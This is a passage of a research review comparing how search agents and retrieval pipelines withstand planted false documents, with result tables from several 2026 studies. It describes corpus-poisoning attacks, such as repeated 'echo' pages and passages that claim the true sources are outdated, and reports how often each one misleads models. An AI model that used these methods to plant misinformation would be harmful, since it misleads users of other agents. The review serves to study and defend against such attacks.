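Rousseau and colleagues' appendix offers a better comparison because it tests untrained Qwen2.5 models under the same conditions. Averaged over the three dimensions, the 7B model's accuracy falls from 63% with reliable documents to 29% at 0% quality. Search-R1, of the same size and family, falls from 80% to 35%. Both keep a little under half of their correct answers, so training did not make Search-R1's accuracy proportionally more fragile. The models differ in the runs that don't end in a correct answer, where the untrained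 model gains 13 points of credit for not answering and Search-R1 gains 2.

The reliability-aware score also depends on model size, but it doesn't rise steadily with it. At 0% quality, the untrained 14B model scores 0.44, close to the 7B model's 0.42, but the 32B model scores 0.66, about the same as the recalculated score for GPT-5-nano at low effort. SpiqaDR scores 0.48, slightly above the untrained 3B model's 0.44, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make an agent less willing to abstain.

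Yang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had removed. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but within 100 training steps that fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs. The model family, size and search engine stayed the same, so the recipe must be responsible. But the recipe includes the training data as well as the reward, and every training question had an answer in the corpus, so the model never met a case in which abstaining was right. The abstentions lost in training were also poorly targeted, since every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

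The evidence that training makes agents more credulous is weaker. Search-R1 switched to a planted answer four to five points more often than the 7B model it started from. When Yang and colleagues repeated the training, two runs gave 63% and 69% with eight false documents, against 61% for the untrained model. All these gaps are in the same direction, but most are within the sampling error of about seven points on the untrained model's score. The loss of abstention is much larger. The untrained model already tended to accept what it read, and after training it almost stopped saying that it didn't know.

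## What happens when a false claim is repeated across many documents?

Nothing in Rousseau and colleagues' simulator made the false documents agree with each other, so an agent that kept searching could look for the answer that recurred. But when many pages repeat one false claim, the recurring answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues tested how agents handle this by adding one, three or eight pages that echoed a false claim to their Wikipedia corpus, for 1,114 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They left the primary evidence in the corpus, so an agent could still find it with the right query.

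### True and false echoes with the same wording

One question is when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's Wikipedia article gives the year as 1887, when his father handed him control of The San Francisco Examiner. The eight documents that repeat the false claim also name Hearst as the employer, but they give the year as 1890 without any support.

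The matching true echoes differed only in that "1887" replaced "1890" in the titles and text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could barely tell the two versions apart, scoring 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-32B wrote the echoes for 507 questions and Phi-4 for the other 607. With eight false echoes, Search-R1 switched to the false answer at nearly the same rate in both sets (70.5% and 67.6%), so the effect doesn't depend on one model's writing style.

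Repeating a claim swayed the agents whether the claim was true or false. Yang and colleagues tested Search-R1 and Qwen2.5 models without search training (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). Eight repetitions of a true claim raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, and eight of a false claim lowered it to 5–9%. To tell whether a repeated claim is true, an agent has to search for a passage that supports it.

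### How often agents switched

The table shows conditional deference, which counts only questions the agent answered correctly on the clean corpus. The last two columns cover all questions and show evidence reach and accuracy with eight echoes. AutoRefine appears twice because its developers trained one version from a raw language model and another from a chat model. AWA-RL is a search agent whose training included a reward for abstaining.

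| System | Deference, 1 echo | 3 echoes | 8 echoes | Reach, 8 echoes | Correct, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained for search* | | | | | |
| Search-R1 | 46.0 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| ZeroSearch | 53.0 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| AutoRefine (chat) | 47.8 | 63.0 | 72.2 | 13.0 | 8.8 |
| AutoRefine (raw) | 40.5 | 57.2 | 59.8 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| ReSearch | 43.5 | 64.5 | 68.9 | 20.9 | 9.4 |
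| R1-Searcher | 33.3 | 54.2 | 61.9 | 21.0 | 12.5 |
| AWA-RL | 48.4 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 19.8 | 6.0 |
| *Prompted only* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7 | 67.0 | 62.5 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 10.8 | 3.8 |

A single false page caused more than half of the damage in every row. Most of the further rise came between one echo and three, probably because each search returns three passages and three echoes can fill all of them. Adding five more echoes made much less difference, and deference fell slightly for Qwen2.5-3B.

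A single page may have such a large effect because it answers the whole question at once. An echo links Flannery to a date, while the true answer is spread over two articles, and a search that repeats the question's wording will tend to favour the page that contains all of it. Another of Yang and colleagues' conditions supports this explanation. When they added three paraphrases of the primary evidence, Search-R1's accuracy rose by only about four points, to 28.2% and 32.6% on the two sets of questions. With eight true echoes, it reached 62.5% and 50.7%. The comparison is rough because the number of added pages differs, but the audit is probably measuring the effect of directness as well as repetition. Echoes might have a smaller effect on single-hop questions, where the true page also answers directly.

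In a separate set of runs with eight echoes, the larger Qwen2.5-32B did no better than Qwen2.5-7B, deferring on 63% of questions compared with 61%. The 7B model's figure in the table is 58.8%, which gives an idea of how much its score varies between runs. Changing the search engine also made little difference. Search-R1 deferred on 72.2% of questions with another meaning-based retriever, BGE, and on 64.1% with the keyword method BM25.

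### Stopping at the first answer

On the Hearst question, Search-R1 searched for Flannery's work as an architect, received three echoes and answered 1890. It never looked up Hearst.

Many runs ended early in this way. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus, but only 1.89 and 1.91 in the two conditions with eight echoes. The drop was about the same whether the echoes were true or false, so the agent seems to stop because it has found an answer, regardless of how well that answer is supported. On a two-hop question, an agent that stops before its second search may never see the article that shows which answer is correct.

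Allowing more searches doesn't help an agent that stops before reaching the limit. With a limit of eight searches instead of four, Search-R1 still averaged only 2.02 searches when eight echoes were present, and its deference was 66.2%. Returning five passages per search didn't help either, with deference at 72.1%.

Yang and colleagues also tried hiding every passage that an agent had already seen. This hardly changed deference with eight echoes, because an agent whose searches return only echoes needs three searches to get through all eight, and most agents stop sooner. With one echo, hiding it after the first search lowered R1-Searcher's deference from 33.3% to 24.1% and ReSearch's from 43.5% to 32.0%.

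Agents that keep searching can also go wrong. AWA-RL still made 3.01 searches with eight echoes, compared with 3.19 on the clean corpus, and switched on 58.6% of questions. The content of the extra searches matters. Another question asks who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile. The song's article credits Phil Hanseroth, but the echoes name Tim Hanseroth, who plays in Carlile's band. Search-R1 searched a second time, using the query "Tim Hanseroth". It correctly learned that he writes songs for Carlile and took this as confirmation, although it doesn't show who wrote this song.

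### What changes when the agent finds the primary evidence

Yang and colleagues argue that agents fail mainly at finding evidence rather than weighing it. They split the clean-correct questions by whether the agent had retrieved the primary evidence. They did this for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one with no search training, one with exact-match training, and one with training that also penalised wrong answers. All figures except the number of echoes are percentages.

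| Version | Echoes | Reach | Deference with the evidence | Deference without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search training | 1 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 52.2 |
| No search training | 3 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 67.1 |
| No search training | 8 | 20.1 | 30.8 | 69.7 |
| Exact match | 1 | 72.0 | 27.0 | 56.8 |
| Exact match | 3 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 72.2 |
| Exact match | 8 | 31.2 | 33.7 | 81.9 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 1 | 65.4 | 31.2 | 66.3 |
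| Penalty for wrong answers | 3 | 31.7 | 27.6 | 80.5 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 8 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 84.5 |

With eight copies of the false claim, agents that had seen the primary passage switched answers on 25–34% of questions, no more often than with one copy. Agents that hadn't seen it did so on 70–85%. The share of questions on which agents found the passage fell from 53–72% to 20–31%. This suggests that an agent can resist eight copies if it sees the primary passage, but that the copies usually keep it from doing so.

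The comparison has a selection problem because the runs that found the evidence are not a random sample. A run may reach Hearst's article because the model already knew about his link with Flannery, or because the echoes ranked low for its queries. Either could make the agent less likely to switch, regardless of how it judged the article. The selection also gets stricter as echoes are added. The model without search training finds the evidence for about half of these questions with one echo but only a fifth with eight, and those may be the easiest questions. Deference could therefore stay level in this shrinking group even if eight echoes were much harder to overrule than one.

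The group is also small. The model without search training answered roughly 200 questions correctly on the clean corpus, so the group, a fifth of those, has about 40. The model's 30.8% deference rate therefore has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is too wide to establish that eight documents repeating the false claim influence the model no more than one does.

Lost reach does not explain the whole rise in deference. The exact-match version's overall deference with eight echoes is the average of its two groups, weighted by reach:

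$$0.312 \times 33.7 + 0.688 \times 81.9 \approx 67\%$$

The same calculation for one echo gives 35%, so overall deference rose by about 32 points. If reach had stayed at 72% while the two deference rates changed as they did, overall deference would have risen only to 47%, so by this measure lost reach accounts for 20 of the 32 points. If reach had fallen while the two rates stayed at their one-echo values, overall deference would have risen by only 12 points. Much of the rest comes from runs that never found the evidence, in which the agent switched more often when there were more copies to read.

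Requiring agents to search more is a more direct test, because it raises reach without relying on the agent to choose more searches. Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 complete at least three searches before answering and hid passages it had already seen. With one echo, its deference fell from 40.3% to 20.2%. With eight, its reach over all questions rose from 14.0% to 29.5%, but its deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%. It answered 11.0% of the questions correctly, so even if all those answers came from runs that had found the evidence, most runs that found it still failed to give the right answer.

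Yang and colleagues' explanation is that agents without their training search for the false answer by name, and still side with the majority of documents, which repeat the false claim, after retrieving the primary passage. The second behavior is hard to reconcile with their claim that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. Finding the evidence clearly helps, but agents pushed to find it seem to use it less well than agents that find it on their own.

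### Does reinforcement learning make deference worse?

Yang and colleagues conclude that it does, mainly because Search-R1 deferred a few points more than the 7B model it started from. They also ran exact-match training on three models, with mixed results. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training.

| Model | Deference, 1 echo | 3 echoes | 8 echoes | Correct, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
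| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7 → 42.7 | 67.0 → 69.4 | 62.5 → 71.5 | 2.8 → 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 → 35.2 | 57.2 → 59.5 | 58.8 → 67.7 | 5.5 → 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3 → 33.8 | 67.5 → 61.3 | 70.0 → 66.7 | 3.8 → 9.8 |

With eight echoes, deference rose by about nine points in both Qwen models and fell by three in Llama. With one echo, it fell in two of the three models. Each figure for a trained model comes from a single run, and so few questions count towards the measure that sampling error alone could produce several of these differences.

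The 7B results suggest why training might help against one false page and hurt against eight. In the tests with BGE, training raised the model's searches per clean question from 1.22 to 2.51. With one echo in the corpus, a second search has a good chance of reaching the true article, and the trained model found the evidence more often than before (72.0% of clean-correct questions, against 52.6%). Eight echoes can fill the second page of results as well as the first, so the extra search helps less.

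Training also removed most of the model's abstentions, which count as resisting the echoes. The prompt allowed the models to abstain both before and after training. On questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, the 3B and 7B Qwen models abstained 36% and 49% of the time before training, and Llama only 5%. Deference with eight echoes rose after training in both Qwen models but not in Llama. Lost abstentions may explain some of the increase, but three models are too few to establish this. A result from the released Search-R1 also counts against it. When Yang and colleagues gave Search-R1 a prompt that permits abstention, it abstained on about a third of the questions with deleted evidence, yet its deference with eight echoes stayed about the same (66.0%, compared with 64.4% under its own prompt).

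The measure also covers different questions before and after training. With BGE, the 7B model answered 14.8% of clean questions correctly before training and 25.8% after. It probably learned to answer the added questions by searching, and cannot answer them from memory when the search results are false. The deference rate can therefore rise even as the model answers more questions correctly. With eight echoes, all three models answered more questions correctly after training than before, though none answered more than 10% correctly.

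The choice of starting model can matter at least as much. The two versions of AutoRefine differ by 12 points with eight echoes, more than any change in the table above. Exact-match training clearly fails to teach agents to resist repeated claims, but the evidence that it makes them more susceptible comes only from Qwen models tested with many echoes.

### Copies also persuade models that were not trained to search

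Research agents can make the same mistake without this kind of training. In *Evidence Laundering* (2026), Zhou and colleagues tested deep research agents, which search at length to produce reports, without changing the underlying models. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the work, the agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. An outcome reward for search therefore can't be the only cause of the mistake.

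Experiments without search show more clearly how models weigh copies of a claim. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four general models news reports about invented people and asked whether the reported claim was true. The models had no memory of these people and could not search for more evidence. The table shows how often each model accepted the 80 false claims.

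| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

Both small models, phi4 and Llama, accepted most of the claims after seeing three word-for-word copies, each under a different outlet's name. They accepted fewer with ten copies than with three. Part of phi4's drop came from answers that reached the length limit before giving a verdict, but that doesn't explain Llama's drop, so acceptance doesn't simply increase with the number of copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more to wording. It accepted every claim that appeared in three different versions, while the increase in its acceptance from one report to three identical copies could have been due to chance.

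Outlet names also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. The small models relied partly on the number of outlets, which is sensible if the outlets do their own reporting but misleading if they reprint the same story.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found more resistance to repetition. They studied how a model's answer shifts when an outside source proposes a candidate answer, such as a calculator that reports 137 for a sum that equals 127. Most of their models gave an exact repetition of a message much less weight than the message's first effect would predict. A second, distinct message still moved the answer, but by less than the first.

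The two findings may differ because the experiments tested different situations. Kawada and Kellis tested repetition only on arithmetic, where a model can produce an answer before it reads anything. Metales and colleagues chose people about whom the models could have no information. In their experiment too, copies had much less effect when the claims contradicted familiar facts. Phi4 accepted 7% of such claims without any report and 24% after three copies. Memory seems to protect against repetition, as it protected the agents in Rousseau and colleagues' tests against false documents in general.

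Neither result shows that search agents would discount the echoes in Yang and colleagues' audit. Those echoes are paraphrases, so a model that ignores only exact duplicates would still count each one. They also have no source labels, so the agent has no evidence that they share an origin.

A model given that information may not use it. Metales and colleagues added a note to the three identical copies saying they were all reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted none of the claims, but phi4 still accepted 82% and Llama 74%. When the three reports were worded differently and the note called them rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 36% and phi4 accepted 99%. The open search agents in the audit are closer in size to phi4 and Llama than to Gemini, so source labels alone might not help them much.

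Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help either if they all read the same material. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents sharing a feed accepted rumours more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

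A model can be right to give weight to agreement, since independent reports do support one another. A fuller test would compare copies of one report with the same number of independent reports. *GraphEcho* (2026) includes such a comparison for agents that read evidence from a graph. One condition repeats a single item in several forms, and another uses five items of distinct origin. Yang and colleagues' audit doesn't include this comparison, so it can't show whether agents would trust eight independent sources more than eight repetitions of one source.

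Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. About 7% of the groups of copies spanned six or more outlets, so eight copies of one story would be unusual but realistic. The true share is probably higher, for two reasons. The sample covered only about 28% of the collection, and the detector missed all 600 rewrites that three language models produced as a test, which are the closest equivalent to the echoes in the audit.

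## Do search agents resist false documents better than standard retrieval pipelines?

Prompted agents usually resist false documents better than standard retrieval pipelines, at least when one false document appears among genuine ones. A limited literature search found no study that makes this comparison for outcome-trained agents such as Search-R1. Rousseau et al. and Yang et al. tested trained agents, but mainly against other agents rather than against a pipeline that searches once.

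### Three possible causes

A search agent can differ from a standard pipeline in three ways. It searches in a loop, its developers may have trained it to search, and it may use a different underlying model. Any of these could change how often a false document misleads it, so an experiment has to keep two of them the same to measure the effect of the third.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | Closest available test |
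|---|---|---|
| The search loop | One model, without search training, in a pipeline and in a loop | Korn; Dong and colleagues |
| The training | One model in the same loop, before and after search training | Yang and colleagues |
| The underlying model | Different models in the same design | Dong and colleagues |

The effects can work against each other. Suppose that a false document misleads an untrained model on 50% of questions in a standard pipeline and on 40% in a loop, and that after training it misleads the same model on 55% in the same loop. The overall difference is the sum of two effects:

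$$\underbrace{55 - 50}_{\text{overall}} = \underbrace{(40 - 50)}_{\text{loop}} + \underbrace{(55 - 40)}_{\text{training}}$$

In this example, repeated searching helped and the training did harm. Someone who compared only the trained agent with the pipeline would see a rise of five points and might wrongly attribute it to repeated searching.

### Search-R1's lead on a clean corpus

Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with a standard retrieval pipeline, and Search-R1 scored clearly higher. But all the passages came from an ordinary copy of Wikipedia, where an agent loses very little accuracy by believing everything it reads, so the comparison doesn't test how either system handles false documents.

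Accuracy on a clean corpus also poorly predicts robustness. In Korn's experiment, three designs answered between 91.5% and 92.4% of questions correctly without a false document. The same kind of false document then misled them on 24.4% to 81.9% of the questions they had answered correctly.

An agent can score higher than a pipeline when false documents are present even if they overturn a larger share of its correct answers, because it had more correct answers to begin with. Out of 100 questions, a pipeline might answer 30 correctly and an agent 43 before false documents are added, roughly the published averages. If false documents then overturned 60% of the pipeline's correct answers and 70% of the agent's, the pipeline would still have 12 correct answers and the agent about 13.

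### One model in four designs

Korn isolated the effect of the design by using GPT-5-mini throughout. He took 921 single-hop questions from Natural Questions, planted one false passage for each, and ran them through four designs:

- The standard pipeline receives ten passages.
- The agent can search as often as it likes, with ten passages per search, and can open a particular passage for a closer look.
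- The recursive design gives the model every passage from every article that appears in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. The model writes code to inspect them and hands portions to further copies of itself.
- The debate design gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue over the answer, and another copy writes the final response.

The two kinds of false passage gave the same wrong answer to each question. One plainly contradicted the true answer in the style of an encyclopedia. The other also claimed that the sources giving the true answer were outdated, and it turned up in the results for almost every question.

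The table shows attack success rates (%), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It includes only questions that the design answered correctly without the false passage and for which it retrieved that passage during the attack.

| Design | Plain contradiction | Contradiction that also discredits the true sources |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pipeline | 49.3 (44.9–53.7) | 81.9 (79.3–84.5) |
| Agent | 14.9 (11.9–17.9) | 43.8 (40.5–47.2) |
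| Recursive | 16.1 (13.6–18.7) | 24.4 (21.6–27.3) |
| Debate | 44.7 (39.4–50.3) | 45.5 (41.3–49.7) |

The agent did better than the pipeline by 34 points against a plain contradiction and by 38 points against the discrediting passage, and neither gap is plausibly due to chance. But the search loop did not make the model much less sensitive to the discrediting claim itself. On questions where the search returned the plain contradiction in one run and the discrediting passage in the other, that claim raised the attack success rate by 32 points for the pipeline and 30 points for the agent.

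Korn also argues that the loop amplifies this kind of persuasion. Of the agent's wrong answers, 63% repeated words such as "outdated" from the false passage, compared with 34% of the pipeline's. But the agent gave far fewer wrong answers, so such words appeared in about 170 of its responses and 227 of the pipeline's. The agent also tends to describe its search in its answer, which gives it more opportunity to repeat what it read. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the loop made the false claim more persuasive.

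### Why the loop might help

Korn's explanation is that an agent can take an informal majority vote across documents. One question was who became chief executive of Wipro in 2016. The pipeline gave the planted name, Rishad Premji, but the agent correctly chose Abidali Neemuchwala because most of the documents it found named him.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the pipeline also received genuine passages alongside the false one and could have counted them. Further searches may have brought the agent more passages supporting the true answer. Reading the results over several turns may also have made the model more critical of them. Giving the pipeline more passages without letting it search again, which Korn proposes as future work, could separate these possibilities.

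Voting also helps only while false documents are in the minority, so a search loop could protect a model well against Korn's single false passage but poorly against the eight documents repeating a false claim in Yang and colleagues' audit.

### Wrong answers and undecided ones

The attack success rates above include many responses that named both answers without choosing between them. This distorts the debate design's result most. With the discrediting passage, 478 of its 921 responses counted as successful attacks, but only 14 stated a wrong answer outright. The next table instead shows the percentage of correct answers, then of wrong ones. It covers all 921 questions, including those for which the design never retrieved the false passage.

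| Design | No false passage | Plain contradiction | Discrediting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pipeline | 92.0 / 3.5 | 63.5 / 23.1 | 16.5 / 72.6 |
| Agent | 92.4 / 2.3 | 83.9 / 6.4 | 51.5 / 29.3 |
| Recursive | 91.5 / 6.8 | 77.5 / 16.3 | 69.1 / 29.2 |
| Debate | 56.6 / 2.0 | 41.5 / 1.9 | 26.8 / 1.5 |

The agent also does better than the pipeline on this measure. The recursive design no longer looks clearly safer than the agent, since the discrediting passage led each to a wrong answer about 29% of the time. The recursive design was still more useful, because it answered correctly far more often and seldom left the question open.

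That advantage may come from dilution, since the false passage was one of about 2,600 in the recursive design and one of ten in the pipeline. It may also come from how the model compared passages, and Korn acknowledges that his experiment can't separate the two effects. The extra reading makes the recursive design slow, with a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for the pipeline.

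The debate design rarely stated a falsehood, but it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions when the documents contained nothing false. Korn's version differs from the published system in several ways, so it is not a fair test of debate in general.

### How far these results extend

All the questions were single-hop, and Korn selected them so that good evidence was easy to find. The agent might have to search harder for correct answers to multi-hop questions.

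GPT-5-mini probably also knew many of the answers already. Korn suspects that this favoured the pipeline, because the agent's instructions to search may discourage the model from using its memory. If so, the loop's true benefit is larger than he measured. But the pipeline seems to have relied on its passages too, since one of its published wrong answers begins "According to the provided context".

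Most importantly for agents like Search-R1, the experiment tested a prompted agent. It isolates the effect of the loop for one capable general model and provides no evidence about the effects of outcome training.

### Seventeen models on the live web

Dong and colleagues tested many more models, so their results can show whether the benefit of a loop depends on the model. They ran 300 cases three times each in three designs. The fixed search workflow sends the user's question to Google word for word and gives the model the results, so it is a standard pipeline on the live web. In the tool-calling design, the model writes its own queries and can search up to three times. In the deep research design, the model splits the question into smaller ones, searches for each, and considers whether it needs another round.

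The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for ten of the 17 models in the first two designs. The last two columns cover only the 60 misinformation cases.

| Model | All cases, fixed workflow | All cases, tool calling | Misinformation, fixed workflow | Misinformation, tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5 | 77.8 | 96.7 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0 | 77.3 | 97.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 70.8 | 93.9 | 81.1 |
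| Kimi-K2 | 81.9 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, earlier release | 78.7 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, later release | 43.4 | 36.1 | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9 | 4.9 | 43.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5 | 18.4 | 5.0 | 35.6 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8 | 4.6 | 18.1 | 10.6 |
| Average of all 17 | 63.1 | 49.3 | 72.9 | 61.4 |

GPT-4.1-mini in the fixed workflow had the highest overall rate, 90.5%. Tool calling lowered the overall rate for every model and the misinformation rate for 15 of the 17. The misinformation rate for the other two, DeepSeek-R1 and the later Qwen3-235B, rose by a few points, a difference that means little with 60 cases.

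Deep research reduced the success of misinformation more than tool calling did. Across the four models that ran in all three designs (GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1), misinformation succeeded in an average of 90% of trials in the fixed workflow, 82% with tool calling and 62% with deep research.

Searching in a loop lowered GPT-5-mini's attack success rate by about 34 points in both studies. The rate fell from 49.3% to 14.9% in Korn's test with a plain contradiction, and from 43.9% to 10.1% in Dong and colleagues' misinformation cases. The close match is partly luck, since the studies used different questions and definitions of success. GPT-4.1-mini's rate in the misinformation cases fell by only six points, so Korn's figures, which come from GPT-5-mini, probably overstate what most models would gain from a loop.

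The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice between these two designs. Misinformation misled Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 18% of trials even in the fixed workflow, but misled GPT-4.1 in 93% with tool calling. Model size does not explain all of this difference, since the two releases of Qwen3-235B have the same number of parameters but had rates of 88% and 24% in the fixed workflow.

The gap between models depends partly on the filter that Dong and colleagues used, since a case that misleads Qwen3-8B may be a weak test for a stronger model. In a separate experiment on advertising, they found 27 cases that also misled GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning effort. At medium effort, those cases misled GPT-5-mini in 30.9% of trials, compared with 6.2% for cases that had misled only Qwen3-8B.

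### Is the comparison fair to the pipeline?

In Dong and colleagues' set-up, the planted page appears only in the first search, which favours agents that search repeatedly. These agents can recover in later searches, while the fixed workflow cannot search again. When the researchers forced a tool-calling agent to search three times and moved the planted page to the third search, the attack succeeded more often. On the real web, a false claim might turn up in several searches.

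A tool-calling agent may also decide that it doesn't need to search. It then never receives the planted page, and the case counts as a failed attack. This is an advantage of letting a model decide when to search, but it is not evidence that the model judges sources well.

The misinformation cases are harder for an agent than Korn's questions. In one, the question is what evidence supports the claim that a new migraine drug called Neurozap causes severe liver damage. The drug appears to be invented, so a second search is unlikely to find a page that refutes the claim. An agent can at best notice that only one page supports it. This may explain why most models gained little from tool calling.

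The position of the planted page mattered much less. For GPT-4.1-mini in the fixed workflow, the attack success rate was 94.6% when the page came first, 90.1% when it was at a random position in the middle and 90.5% when it came last.

All these rates assume that a misleading page is already among the results. To gauge how common poor pages are, Dong and colleagues collected 8,933 Google results for 1,000 plausible queries. A language model flagged 4.3% of the results as probable content farms, sites that publish large amounts of shallow text to attract search traffic. Such pages are not necessarily false. In another test, Qwen3-8B changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions when given a search tool, most often towards accepting a risky treatment.

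### The missing experiment

These results can't simply be added to the findings on training. Yang and colleagues found that outcome training changed Qwen2.5 and Llama models' deference to repeated false claims by at most nine points in either direction. Korn and Dong and colleagues measured how a loop affected general models that received one false page. Combining the two would assume that a loop helps Qwen2.5-7B as much as it helps GPT-5-mini. Tool calling lowered the misinformation rate of Qwen3-8B, the closest model in the table above, by 13 points, compared with 34 for GPT-5-mini.

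Adding false documents to either of two existing experiments would provide most of what a direct comparison needs. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) runs a standard pipeline, two prompted agents and several trained ones, including Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, in the same code. All of them use one Wikipedia index and receive three passages per search, and the trained agents are trained on the same data for the same number of steps. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) compares prompted and trained search agents using identical retrieval systems.

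The cleanest version would start from one base model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and use it in four ways.

| | One search | Search loop |
|---|---|---|
| Before search training | Standard pipeline | Prompted agent |
| After search training | Trained model in a pipeline | Outcome-trained agent |

Comparing results across the top row isolates the effect of the loop, and comparing them down the right-hand column isolates the effect of training. Running the outcome-trained model in a pipeline is unusual, but it would help explain any effect of training. If the model accepted false passages more readily there too, training must have changed how it reads. If it got worse only as an agent, the cause would more likely be how it searches and when it stops.

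All four systems would need the same corpus, search engine, false documents and permission to abstain. They should also be able to read similar amounts of text. An agent that makes four searches and receives three passages from each can read twelve passages, so the experimenters should include a pipeline that receives twelve at once. Otherwise, an advantage for the agent could come from having more text.

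Multi-hop questions are the natural test for a search agent, but a standard pipeline can answer few of them. Jin and colleagues' pipeline scored 5.8% on MuSiQue, so only about 58 of 1,000 questions would count towards its deference rate. The model's score without documents suggests that it might already know around half of those answers. Single-hop questions would allow a fairer comparison with the pipeline, and multi-hop questions could show how the two agents differ.

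The experimenters should also vary the number of false documents, since an agent that beats the pipeline with one might lose its advantage with eight. They would have to train the agent several times too, because two runs of the same recipe differed by six points in Yang and colleagues' audit, and a single run could easily create or hide a difference of that size.

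## Do larger research agents follow a false document even when they find the true records?

Larger research agents often follow a false document even when they find the true records, especially when the false document states an answer outright and the true records only imply one. Five studies from 2026 tested such agents, which usually search for longer than Search-R1 and sometimes write a full report. Nearly all are general models running in a harness (software that lets a model search and read in a loop), and developers often don't disclose how the models learned to search. So the results show how widespread the failure is, but not whether outcome training causes it.

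### A direct false answer against indirect true records

*DRNoise* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks in which no true document states the answer. The agent has to work it out from business records, and two separate chains of records lead to it. *DRNoise* tests agents on every task with and without one extra document that directly states a different answer. The true records stay in the corpus either way.

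One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The first chain of records begins with a vendor directory, which lists Brindle Components as V-73 and Orison Fabrication as V-18. Other records give certificate expiry dates and the scheduled and actual arrival times of shipments. Together, these records show that only Brindle qualifies. The second chain leads to Brindle through payment account numbers and gate records. The false document is a short trade-publication review that names Orison. A single late shipment or a lapsed certificate for Orison would refute the review, but confirming Brindle takes more records because the agent must also rule out the other suppliers.

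Five models attempted the tasks three times in each condition, in a harness that allows up to 100 rounds and returns five snippets per search. The table shows average percentages.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
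| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by only seven points, but it had answered few questions correctly to begin with. The other four models' accuracy fell by 66 to 88 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell from 70% to 22% in another harness, MiroFlow, so the problem isn't specific to this one.

The researchers conclude that agents often retrieve true records and still follow the false document's direct statement. In one GPT-5.4 run of the benchmark that they examined in detail, the model got 81 tasks right without the false document and 12 with it. It retrieved at least one true record for every task, but that is weak evidence that it had found the truth, because a single record, such as the vendor directory, rarely settles a question. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 retrieved a complete chain for only 16 tasks, down from 45.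 It also tended to stop early, as Search-R1 did among echoes, and its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5.

But stopping early doesn't explain every failure. GPT-5.4 retrieved all the records it needed on 16 tasks, and on at least 10 of them it still gave the false answer. Those 10 were among the 68 tasks on which it switched from the right answer to the planted one. In a similar supplier task, its first seven searches showed that Palisade Coatings qualified and that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the record of the late shipment again, but GPT-5.4 still answered Rook Machining. Without the false document, it had answered correctly after five searches.

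The other 58 switches don't necessarily all involve a lack of evidence either. GPT-5.4 answered 81 tasks correctly on the clean corpus but found only 45 complete chains, so it could often answer correctly without one, perhaps by combining parts of both chains.

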